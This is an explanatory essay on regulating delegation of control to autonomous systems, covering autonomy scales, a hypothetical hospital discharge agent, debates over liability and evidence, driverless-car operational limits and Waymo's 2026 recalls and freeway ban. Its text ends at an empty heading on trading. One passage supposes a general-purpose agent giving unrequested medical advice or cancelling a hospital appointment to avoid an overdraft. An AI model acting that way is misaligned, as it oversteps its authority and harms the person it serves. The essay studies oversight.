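# Regulating the delegation of consequential control to autonomous AI systems

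## What does it mean to delegate control to an autonomous system?

A person or organisation delegates control to a machine by giving it a task and the power to decide how to do it, but remains the source of that power. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the machine acts. The *developer* builds the machine, and the *deployer* puts it to use on a real task. Regulating delegation means deciding who may delegate what, on what evidence, within which limits and under whose supervision, and who pays when harm results. The rules come from many fields, including traffic law, medical regulation, financial supervision, data protection and the law of negligence.

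In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind distinguish delegation from splitting work into parts, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility and so raises questions of accountability. The difference is clearest with general-purpose agents, which are AI systems that plan many kinds of multi-step task and carry them out with software tools. Users instruct these agents in ordinary language, which leaves gaps, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users therefore hand over considerable authority over how the agent does the work. For example, someone who tells an agent to book a cheap flight also lets it decide which airport is near enough and whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable.

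As of December 2026, machines perform many consequential tasks. Driverless taxis carry passengers in American and Chinese cities, trading algorithms place orders on financial markets, and general-purpose agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The insurer Allianz has seven specialised agents working together on claims for spoiled food, according to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators. Medicine has moved more slowly, but a pilot in Utah now lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026).

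### Automated and autonomous

The legal scholar Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, uses cars to distinguish automated from autonomous action. Cruise control is automated because it regulates speed while the driver supervises it and stays in active control. An autonomous car can make decisions without input from a driver, and may not have one. The distinction depends on whether a person makes or approves the choice when the situation arises, regardless of how sophisticated the machinery is. Older law tends to focus on that person. For example, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which Chesterman cites, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and a court determining who caused a crash can start with that driver.

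Most lawyers and engineers would call a system autonomous if it chooses its actions without a person deciding or approving each one, even if it acts for somebody who set the goal and can take the task back. Some writers use the word more strictly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reserves "autonomous" for a system over whose behaviour no principal retains authority, so a self-driving car counts as delegated as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The looser usage, under which that car is autonomous, is more useful for regulation.

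### Capability, autonomy and authority

Discussions of autonomous systems often fail to distinguish between a system's capability (what it can do), its autonomy (how far it acts without a person) and its authority (what it is allowed to do). Human organisations routinely make such distinctions. For example, a junior employee may be capable of signing a contract but still need a manager's approval.

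*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes ExxonMobil's internal review of AI agents. Reviewers first rate a system's capability on a five-level scale, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then choose an "allowed autonomy" level at or below that ceiling, based on the possible damage, whether staff can reverse it, and who will be accountable. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job unsupervised, but a person watches it and approves consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other systems that use the data. Another system helps engineers deal with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but the company restricts it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well. The paper is the company's own account of its practice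 and gives no figures on errors avoided. It shows that an organisation can run a capable system below its ceiling, but not whether ExxonMobil chose the right levels.

Authority, unlike capability, also depends on place. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of a machine that can administer medication but is not thereby authorised to do so in a clinic. A robot's permission to work alone in a warehouse does not extend to a care home. Greater capability does not bring greater authority either. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in running computer services, describes a fault-finding agent that can only read data. The agent becomes more capable when it selects its own diagnostic queries, but it still cannot change anything.

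A principal can grant permission by contract, instruction or company policy, and a public body can grant it by licence or general rule. A hospital's consent would not be enough to let an agent change prescriptions if the law reserved that act to doctors.

### Three scales of autonomy

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The best-known scale today is in J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014. The DRCF has a five-step spectrum for AI services. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

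| Level | SAE: division of the driving | DRCF: kind of machine | Feng and colleagues: role of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation: a person does all the driving | – | – |
| 1 | Driver assistance: the system helps, for example by holding a speed | Tool: does what the user asks in the moment | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Partial: the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road | Assistant: plans a few steps and proposes them | Collaborator: shares planning and work with the agent and can take over |
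| 3 | Conditional: the system does all the driving within set conditions, and a person must respond if it requests help | Operator: completes a bounded workflow after the user authorises it | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | High: as level 3, but nobody need respond | Collaborator: starts and coordinates work, with human approval for high-impact decisions | Approver: resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions |
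| 5 | Full: the system drives without set conditions | Autonomous actor: makes decisions and manages resources with little human help | Observer: can watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off |

The rows do not correspond across columns, and the same word can mean different things in different columns. For example, an "operator" in the DRCF's spectrum is a machine that completes a job such as an expense claim, while in Feng and colleagues' scale it is the human's role at the lowest level of autonomy.

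The SAE levels describe how the design divides the driving between person and system, not how well either performs. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver. A level also applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at level 2 for part of a trip and at level 3 for another part. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the use of the levels in regulation, quotes SAE's statement that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) likewise describes the first edition's levels as "descriptive rather than normative, and technical rather than legal".

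The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for law, because at level 3 the system takes over watching the road. The level 3 driver must still "be ready to respond to a request to intervene", in the wording reproduced by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), but level 4 drops that expectation. In Chesterman's main example, the safety driver of a nominally level 2 car behaved as though it were level 3. The car, an Uber test vehicle, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking, but Uber had disabled that function to reduce erratic behaviour. The car had no alert for the safety driver, who had most likely been watching a streamed video for twenty minutes.

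A car's automation level therefore does not show that it is safe. Safe Autonomy's *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) points out that SAE does not present J3016 as a safety standard, and judges that a car meeting only the minimum requirements for level 2 or 3 is unlikely to be safe. The levels are not successive stages of improvement either. According to a commentary on Robohub, SAE added language to the second edition saying that the numbering was not an ordering.

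The DRCF's spectrum is a looser measure because it ranks "autonomy and sophistication" together. Moving from tool to actor requires more initiative, memory and coordination, so a high rank reflects capability as well as independence. In March 2026 the DRCF put most practical deployments at the assistant or operator tier and called the top two tiers mostly theoretical. But agents that complete a day's software work without help are already closer to the collaborator tier.

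Feng and colleagues try to isolate autonomy by holding everything else fixed, including the agent's model, tools and computer. The agent's task is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. At level 4, the agent plans and writes the whole report, stopping only when it needs something like a password or final confirmation of the format. This makes the level of autonomy a choice for the designer, so the researchers can propose that outside bodies certify an agent's maximum level. They concede that a disengaged approver may end up rubber-stamping the agent's requests. A level 4 agent with an inattentive approver is hard to distinguish from a level 5 agent.

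### Why a high level need not mean high stakes

How autonomous a system is does not determine how much harm it can do. Feng and colleagues describe a highly autonomous agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can do little damage because its only tool is a calculator. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) compare two designs for public offices. One agent continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal page, with read-only access to its sources. The other acts only when an official triggers each step, but a step may send a formal notice or alter an official record. The second agent has far less autonomy but can do far more harm. They note that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. Similarly, the low-speed shuttle without user controls that Robohub mentions counts as level 4, while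 a less autonomous level 2 system may steer a car at motorway speed.

A task's stakes need to be measured separately from the autonomy of whoever performs it. Tomašev and colleagues make this distinction, listing criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and reversibility separately from autonomy. In medicine, *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts agents into four tiers by how severe and how direct the harm from an error would be, from administrative confusion to immediate injury.

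Autonomy still affects risk because it removes chances to catch a mistake. *ARC* argues that the evidence required of a system should always rise with its level of autonomy, since a highly autonomous machine can do harm at scale before anyone can intervene. That is sound when the task stays the same, but a poor guide for comparing different tasks, because a rule based on autonomy alone would require a lot of evidence for the calculator and little for the official notice.

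### What regulators can do

Chesterman takes regulation to mean public control of an activity. That covers commands backed by penalties, and also taxes, subsidies, accreditation and supervised self-regulation.

Some rules apply before any harm occurs, by requiring a test, an approval or a design feature, so they depend on foresight. One example is the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, whose formal approval China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June. Other rules apply after harm, when victims sue, prosecutors bring charges or investigators establish the cause. These can use the facts of an actual accident, but they come too late for the person hurt, and they prevent harm only so far as firms fear having to pay. The two kinds can overlap. After the Tempe crash, Uber withdrew its test cars from four cities, and when the cars returned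 eight months later, they were limited to 25 miles per hour and did not drive at night or in wet weather.

Rules also differ in whether they prescribe a feature or a result. A technology rule prescribes a feature, such as the traceable logs that the UK's data protection regulator requires, according to the DRCF. An inspector can easily check for a log, but a prescribed feature may outlive its usefulness. A performance standard prescribes a result and lets engineers choose how to achieve it, but the result has to be defined and measured. Under Germany's ordinance on autonomous driving, for example, approval of an operating area requires proof that the vehicle does not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the same ordinance elsewhere demands operation free of hazard, which is a different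 standard and probably impossible to meet.

A management rule governs how a firm runs itself, such as who assesses risks, who signs off and who reviews incidents. One example is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named people in financial firms answerable for their areas. A regulator could also require a company to run a review like ExxonMobil's. Such rules suit technology that changes too fast for a fixed specification, but a firm can follow its procedure faithfully and still make a bad decision.

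### A hospital discharge agent

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that helps a hospital discharge patients. One component compares the hospital's medication records with the pharmacy's, another deals with insurers and bookings, and a third drafts instructions for the patient. The agent may read charts and compare lists on its own, and it may propose instructions to a clinician. It may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order. If the two records disagree about a patient's dose of a blood thinner, for example, the agent may identify the discrepancy on its own but may not change the standing order to resolve it.

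At first the agent only flags the conflict and drafts a summary, and a doctor checks both. Hospitals have begun to test something similar. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports on summaries that software drafted from health records and clinicians signed off. Such drafts raise familiar legal questions about whether the draft was accurate, whether the hospital used the records lawfully, and whether the doctor took reasonable care. The usual position, as described in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), is that a clinician who reviews and endorses the output remains accountable for it.

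Suppose the doctor, who has forty patients, now signs whatever the agent drafts. The agent's formal authority has not changed, but its suggestion has become the decision in practice. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar situation in its *SCHUFA* ruling on a German credit agency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reads the case as treating the credit score itself as the decision, because the lender adopted it without further assessment. By analogy, a patient's lawyer would ask whether the doctor exercised any judgement and had a real opportunity to overrule the draft, which a signature alone would not prove.

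Finally the hospital lets the agent resolve the conflict, set the dose, sign the order and send the patient home. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* stresses the difference between drafting orders for approval and placing them. A colleague can correct a draft in seconds, but by the time anyone notices an error in a placed order, the patient may have taken the wrong dose at home. The first legal question is now whether the hospital and the state had authorised the agent to act. If they had, no doctor reviewed the agent's decision before it caused the injury, so the claim shifts towards the hospital that deployed the agent and the developer that built it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would hold the delegating organisation answerable for the recommendation, the decision and its execution. Staff interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial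 Intelligence in Clinical Work* feared a different outcome, in which they hand over the activity but remain responsible for monitoring it and dealing with the consequences.

Few hospitals are near this last stage. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents in health care work under near-total human oversight, for reasons of safety, regulation and liability. The US government is funding ADVOCATE, a three-year programme to build the first autonomous agent for heart patients authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (Shroff, 2026, *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*). According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should scale with autonomy, or who is accountable when an AI-supported action harms a patient.

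## Does existing regulation lack a theory for such delegation?

Legislators wrote most current rules for machines that people operate, and some scholars argue that regulators therefore have no workable theory of delegation. Such a theory would have to answer six questions:

1. Who may delegate?
2. Which tasks may they delegate?
3. What evidence must they produce first?
4. Within what limits may the system act?
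5. Who answers for harm?
6. When does the authority end, and who can withdraw it?

In most countries a lawyer could answer all six questions for a taxi company that hires a human driver. The company needs an operator's licence, and the job is to carry passengers by road. The driver must first pass a driving test, must keep to the speed limit and may not drive drunk. If the driver carelessly injures somebody, the company or its insurer usually pays, and the state can take away the driver's licence after a serious offence. If the company replaces the driver with software, the answer about evidence is the first to fail, because examiners designed the driving test for people.

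Tomašev and colleagues address some of the same issues, but they intend their framework to inform technical protocols between agents, and a protocol cannot determine who may legally delegate.

### The argument from context

London and Danks (2018), two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, make the strongest argument that current rules cannot supply the evidence, in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*. Regulators have traditionally checked the vehicle and the driver separately. They hold the vehicle to performance standards, such as those for braking, and license the driver after a test of road rules and a short drive, assuming that someone who can handle a simple course can also handle roads outside the test. Neither check covers a machine that makes the driver's decisions. London and Danks first made the argument in a 2017 article. A university release on that article, reprinted by ScienceBlog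 as *Model driverless car regulations after drug approval process, AI ethics experts argue*, quotes London as saying that "we have no comparable system" for evaluating the driving software.

One remedy would be a performance standard for the software, as the US Department of Transportation suggested in 2016. Researchers would develop new performance measures, officials would set thresholds, and the tests would join the existing federal vehicle standards. London and Danks object that a performance standard assumes a known context of use. A standard for an engine component can state the conditions in which the component works, because other parts of the car largely determine them. With cruise control, the driver ensures the right context by judging whether the road and traffic suit a steady speed. Newer versions adjust the speed themselves, but the driver still decides when to switch the system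 on and monitors changing conditions.

An autonomous car takes over that judgement. It has to work out what kind of situation it is in and choose suitable behaviour. People who write standards can no longer rely on a person to keep the system in the right conditions. They also cannot list those conditions in advance, because people want autonomous systems for situations that nobody can fully specify. London and Danks conclude that "it is not even clear that such standards are possible".

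Engineers can learn a good deal about how a car brakes on wet roads by testing it on one. Testing whether it responds correctly to a police officer directing traffic is a much weaker guide to how it will respond to the next officer, who may stand somewhere else and signal differently.

London and Danks list seven uncertainties that the author of a traditional standard assumes somebody has already resolved. Ordinary roads supply examples:

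1. Is the set of situations closed? A shuttle on a fenced campus may meet only a few dozen kinds. A city taxi will eventually meet a loose horse, or something that nobody thought of.
2. Can the car recognise each situation from reliable features? Cones usually mark roadworks, but workers sometimes leave them on the verge after they finish.
3. Do those features hold when the same place changes? A street outside a school is a different place when lessons end.
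4. Do they hold elsewhere? A stopped yellow bus in the United States means that children may be crossing, while many British pupils get off ordinary buses.
5. Can the sensors detect them in all conditions? Snow can hide lane markings.
6. Once the car has identified the situation, does it behave acceptably? It might recognise an ambulance and then stop where the ambulance needs to pass.
7. If the car gets the situation wrong, how quickly and safely can it recover? In the Tempe crash, the software had almost no time left.

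The first of the seven matters most because nobody can check that a car recognises every situation without knowing what the situations are. London and Danks note that many of the seven remained unanswered when they wrote, but they do not call any of them insurmountable.

### Infusion pumps and propellers

The difficulty extends beyond cars. *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability* (Smith, 2022) identifies three features of autonomous systems that strain regulation. Its running example is the infusion pump, which delivers fluids and drugs into a patient's bloodstream. The analysis comes from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York.

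One feature is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. Older pumps keep the dose within preset limits, but newer ones are starting to judge whether a requested dose is dangerous. Clinicians used to make that judgment, and the designers may not know everything the clinicians contributed. The second feature is machine learning. The pump infers a safe dose from patterns in earlier doses instead of applying a fixed rule. The third is an open environment. A patient may be connected to several pumps and under the care of several clinicians, and the pump's training data may not include that combination.

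The transfer of decisions that London and Danks describe for a driver using cruise control also occurs in a hospital. Machine learning adds a separate problem. An inspector can read a fixed dosage rule and ask a pharmacologist whether it is right, but a pattern in a trained model is not written out as text that the inspector can read.

Infusion pumps caused safety problems well before any of them could learn from data. The United States recorded 56,000 incidents involving them from 2005 to 2009, including injuries and deaths. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by recommending software validation and explicit safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also began to consult manufacturers earlier in the design process. An existing regulator can evidently change the evidence it expects without a new theory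 of autonomy, although the FDA did so after five years of incidents.

A second essay, by Smith (2022), in *Inside the Pyramid*, explains why pass/fail tests are insufficient for some automated systems. The maker of an aircraft propeller works from a defined set of hazardous effects and must show that no component failure will cause any of them. Engineers have no such list for automated lane-keeping, which combines several of a car's systems, so they must model how the parts interact with one another and with the road before they can identify the hazards. Smith considers it "arguably infeasible" to write a pass/fail test for every relevant behaviour of such a system, and would treat tests as one kind of evidence within a safety case. Smith also calls for continued assurance throughout a system's life, because a single judgement before release soon goes out of date. The essay draws on engineering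 experience and does not compare accident rates under the two approaches.

### The case against a unified theory

Xu and Borson took the opposite view in *The Future of Legal and Ethical Regulations for Autonomous Robotics* (2018), which treats autonomy as a matter of degree. They call a system autonomous if it makes choices by decision rules that someone set in advance, without explicit human intervention at the time. By this definition, a traffic light that changes when a pressure sensor detects a car has some autonomy, and so does a medical device that releases a drug in response to biological signals. Engineers and lawyers have dealt with such machines for years, and Xu and Borson see a self-driving car as a more complex machine of the same kind.

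Xu and Borson add that each field already has its own tolerance of risk. People put up with failures in an iPhone that they would never accept in a nuclear power station, and American regulation varies accordingly. A company can generally sell a smart speaker without prior approval, and regulators step in if it turns out to be unsafe. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The makers of many medical devices must show the government that their products are safe and effective before selling them. Xu and Borson expect autonomous products to follow the pattern of their field. They consider a unified theory of autonomy "bound to fail" because anyone writing one would have to detach it from the systems it was supposed to govern.

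In *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, Borson and Xu (2022) consider how different fields would apply a principle that almost everybody accepts, that an autonomous system should fail safely. For large drones, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would probably require a predetermined response to loss of contact and check for it before approving the design. For cars, the federal government might instead prescribe several types of sensor and let manufacturers certify their own compliance. California already requires manufacturers to describe how a car reacts outside its operational limits. A court might also later hold that omitting a safeguard was negligent. An engineer who knew only the general principle would not know what to build or who would judge it.

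The best evidence for the view that existing procedures are adequate comes from medical devices. The FDA approved IDx-DR, which examines images of the eye for signs of diabetic eye disease, through its existing route for new types of device. It required software verification and performance tests. But IDx-DR does one task on one kind of image, so the FDA could state the context of use quite precisely, and London and Danks's argument does not apply to a product like that.

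### How far each argument goes

Xu and Borson are right that autonomy comes in degrees, but that does not mean one method of regulation works at every degree. The engineer who installs a traffic light can list every input and response, and the light stays at one junction. A taxi that learned to drive from data moves from place to place, and no one can list every situation it will meet or how it will respond. Because nobody wrote its decision rules in advance, it fits Xu and Borson's own definition less well than the traffic light does.

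Their two papers also support different claims. In 2018 they called existing frameworks the best means of regulating autonomous systems. In 2022 they said those frameworks survive because of path dependence, the tendency of institutions to stay on an earlier course because changing it is difficult. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard. Officials who adapt an old scheme have less training and persuading to do, even if another scheme would work better. Path dependence is a good reason to expect regulators to treat autonomous cars as cars, but it does not show that they should.

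Borson and Xu concede that their approach suits incremental change better than a technology with no regulatory precedent. For such a technology, judges may have to extend general duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, one case at a time. Officials may also apply old requirements that no longer fit, such as having a human operator. When Borson and Xu wrote, for example, the FAA still required every drone to have a remote pilot who could take over manually.

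Clarke (2019), in *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*, is more critical of relying on old law. Contract, negligence, product liability and data protection law all apply to new technology, but uncertainty about how courts will apply them raises costs for innovators, and people who suffer harm may find the courts slow, expensive or out of reach. Clarke considers technology-neutral law largely a myth, because the drafters had older machines in mind. Clarke also cites the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a stall-prevention feature that pilots could not override in practice. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed more than 300 people. Aviation has some of the strictest approval rules of any industry, so the case is a reason not to be too confident in established regimes, although it is unclear whether a general theory of autonomy would have caught the fault.

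London and Danks show that a regulator cannot test an autonomous car once, under fixed conditions, and infer that it will drive safely everywhere. But their stronger claim, that performance standards for such cars may be impossible, is hard to reconcile with their own proposal. Their regulator would set performance standards in the form of "context-sensitive benchmarks", such as a tolerable accident rate or a number of driving hours without human intervention, and would approve a car only for the contexts in which it met them. Their objection is to a single "Go/No Go" decision, which they would replace with staged approval like that used for medicines.

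A regulator can also set a standard without listing every situation. It could limit injuries per million miles on a given city's roads, which would cover whatever situations arise there. London and Danks anticipate part of this when they dismiss a boast of two million accident-free miles as relatively uninformative. Miles driven on an empty motorway are weak evidence of how safely a car will drive on a crowded market street. A regulator can meet that objection by requiring better records of where and when the car drove. Rare and severe events are harder to address, because a car may drive for years before it encounters one.

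Operational limits also help. London and Danks compare a delivery truck that runs from a depot to a few fixed addresses with one that has the same hardware and software but can be sent to any address in the city. They would have the regulator assess the two uses separately, since the second exposes the truck to far more kinds of situation. The restricted use comes close to the well-defined context that a traditional standard needs, but a road closure can still force the truck onto streets that nobody planned for.

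The state has never had a list of situations for human drivers either. It lets them onto open roads after a short test because examiners know roughly how human abilities carry over from one street to another. They don't know this about software, which may handle a difficult junction perfectly and then misread a puddle. The disagreement is therefore about whether enough monitored driving can make up for that missing knowledge. Governments in effect bet that it can, at least within limits, when they approved a global regulation on automated driving in 2026.

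London and Danks also base their remedy on an existing regime, drug regulation. If drug regulators already know how to approve a product whose workings nobody fully understands, then existing regulation as a whole does not lack a theory of evidence, though vehicle regulation may. Xu and Borson can fairly cite this in favor of existing institutions. But it weakens their advice to keep each product within its own field, since London and Danks want to regulate cars like medicines.

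The gap between testing vehicles and licensing drivers is also partly a result of constitutional history. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety and the states license drivers, so driving software spans two jurisdictions. In aviation, one agency, the FAA, certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and controls the airspace. A similar agency for driving would still face the seven uncertainties, but it would clearly be responsible for resolving them.

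### An agent that works across sectors

Xu and Borson assume that each product belongs to a field, which is true of a car or a pump but not of a general-purpose agent. If a woman asks such an agent to manage her elderly father's affairs, it might move money between his accounts, order his repeat prescription and book a car to take him to hospital. Banking, medicines and transport rules each apply to one of these steps, whatever software performs it. These rules are still useful, since a pharmacy can refuse an invalid request from an agent just as it can refuse one from a person.

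Existing sector rules leave two gaps. First, the agent has to recognise when it crosses from errands into medicine, but no sector's regulator is responsible for testing whether it can. If the father mentions that he has felt dizzy since Tuesday, the agent might book an earlier car, or it might tell him to halve a tablet, which is medical advice. This is London and Danks's problem of context, with fields of law in place of road conditions. Second, harm can come from a combination of permitted steps. An agent that is allowed both to cancel appointments and to manage an account might cancel a hospital appointment to keep the account from going overdrawn.

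Agents may also enter strictly regulated fields through the lightest regime. A company could sell the agent as ordinary consumer software, which needs no approval, and customers could then use it for tasks in fields where regulators would expect evidence beforehand. Regulators would have to decide whether the stricter field's rules bind the developer, the customer, or only the bank or pharmacy the agent deals with.

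Regulating the underlying AI model instead would be difficult. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) finds that oversight designed for single-task systems loses its usefulness for general-purpose ones. A regulator can aim at a single goal when a system's applications share risks, but a general-purpose model can be used both to write a will and to plan a dose, which can go wrong in entirely different ways. The paper therefore recommends regulating applications and their impacts, which again means relying on sector rules, despite their gaps.

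A few shared rules might fill those gaps without a complete theory. Borson and Xu themselves accept that some matters, including fail-safe procedures, validation and disclosure about training data, need rules specific to autonomy. A duty to show that an agent recognises regulated acts and stops before performing them would be a similar rule. Each field could still decide how much risk to accept once the agent had stopped.

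### The dispute over AI agents

The same disagreement has returned with general-purpose agents, though lawyers now argue mostly about who is liable for harm. Bloomberg Law's *Agentic AI Is New* sees "little sense" in a new "law of agentic AI" while the technology is young and changes faster than legislation. It argues that the companies that build and use agents can divide most of the existing legal risk by contract. That works between a software supplier and its corporate customer, but a third party whose records the agent deletes has no contract with either and must rely on the general law.

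Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the leading American restatement of agency law, holds that general law can handle delegation to AI agents. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) describes her view with approval: an AI agent is a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys, so its ability to operate independently makes no legal difference. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) likewise finds that US law generally holds the people and organisations behind the agent accountable. A California statute now prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

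These answers keep a company from blaming its software, but they do not settle how to divide responsibility among the companies involved. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Calling the agent a tool also leaves open what evidence its user should have had before deploying it. The law can require safety measures for a tool before anyone is hurt, such as a guard on a chainsaw.

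The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has focused on supervision before and during use. In October 2025, its European technology policy committee published a brief on agentic AI, which it defines as systems that set or refine plans and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. According to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), the committee considers the EU's AI Act a strong foundation but insufficient for such systems, because they operate persistently and adapt as they go. It wants legislators to amend the Act and make oversight continuous.

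The ACM committee thus shares London and Danks's objection to a single decision before release, and applies it to software that can change its own plans. Europe may still not need a new theory for every use of an agent. The authorities that already supervise banks or hospitals could provide continuous oversight, provided that somebody also monitors what the agent does outside their separate remits. British regulators have taken a middle position. The data protection authority insists that existing law applies to agents, but Neely (2026) notes in *AI agents* that it has also raised the limits of that law with the government.

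## How can regulation limit what a system may do, and where?

A regulator can restrict the situations a system may enter even if it cannot list every situation the system will meet. Operational limits are the stated conditions under which a system may act. To work as law, they need a boundary the system can detect and a fallback, which is what the system must do when it reaches the boundary or fails. Rules for driverless vehicles set out both in the most detail.

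### The operational design domain

A driverless vehicle's limits make up its operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines this domain as the operating conditions for which the manufacturer designed the driving system. These may include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. A city shuttle's domain might be marked roads inside the ring road with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., in nothing worse than light rain.

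Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets these boundaries and must show that the vehicle drives safely within them. A vehicle is easier to prove safe in a narrow domain, but it can do less work there. Member states can still regulate where such vehicles circulate. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the area where a vehicle may operate. In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger area in Northern California for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

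### Reaching the edge

The EU regulation prescribes what the driving system must do at the boundary of its domain:

1. Before it starts, it checks that the conditions for its use hold.
2. On the road, it monitors conditions such as rain, fog, light, lane markings and the type of road.
3. It anticipates leaving the domain, for example as dusk approaches.
4. At the boundary, it performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre". It signals to other road users, brings the vehicle to a standstill in the safest possible place, and warns the operator if there is one.
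5. It stays there until its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

Except in a severe failure, the vehicle should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop, and a car at 100 km/h needs about 96. A car that detects the boundary of its domain only on reaching it will therefore stop well outside, so the system has to anticipate the boundary.

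A level 3 car's first fallback is to prompt a person to take over. If nobody responds, China's new mandatory standard requires the car to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre itself and to be capable of changing lanes to do so, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

Stopping is not always safe, since a car can stop in a live traffic lane or on a railway crossing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the new UN driving regulation, under which the fallback should end with the car fully stopped and the parking brake on, though how it gets there should vary with the situation. *ADS* (2026), a comment on the same regulation by the engineering body SAE, notes that manufacturers need not report a car that completes its fallback but stops in an unsafe place. The regulation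 does not define an unsafe place. Under the EU rules, an operator can have a stopped vehicle creep to a better spot at up to 6 km/h, but may not drive it.

### When a car misjudges the edge

A limit that depends on the car's own perception fails if the car misreads the road, or reads it correctly but responds badly. Waymo's cars made both errors in 2026. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, on the day of the incident, it had narrowed the cars' operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when those roads were likely to flood.

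Waymo's cars had more difficulty with roadworks. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

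The problem came back within five months. Three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, but nobody was hurt (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It did this by adding a restriction to the company's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. Days after the ban, the company issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

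The freeway ban is a cruder limit than "stay out of closed lanes", but it is much easier to enforce. A car's map shows whether a road is a freeway, whereas Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to detect whether a lane was closed. However, the ban also rules out freeway trips that would have been safe. California's new rules use the same approach for emergencies. Officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, and a company whose cars violate it risks its permit, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. If the company sends the zone to its fleet as a map change, the limit holds even for a car that fails to recognise a fire engine.

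### Caps and stop functions in trading

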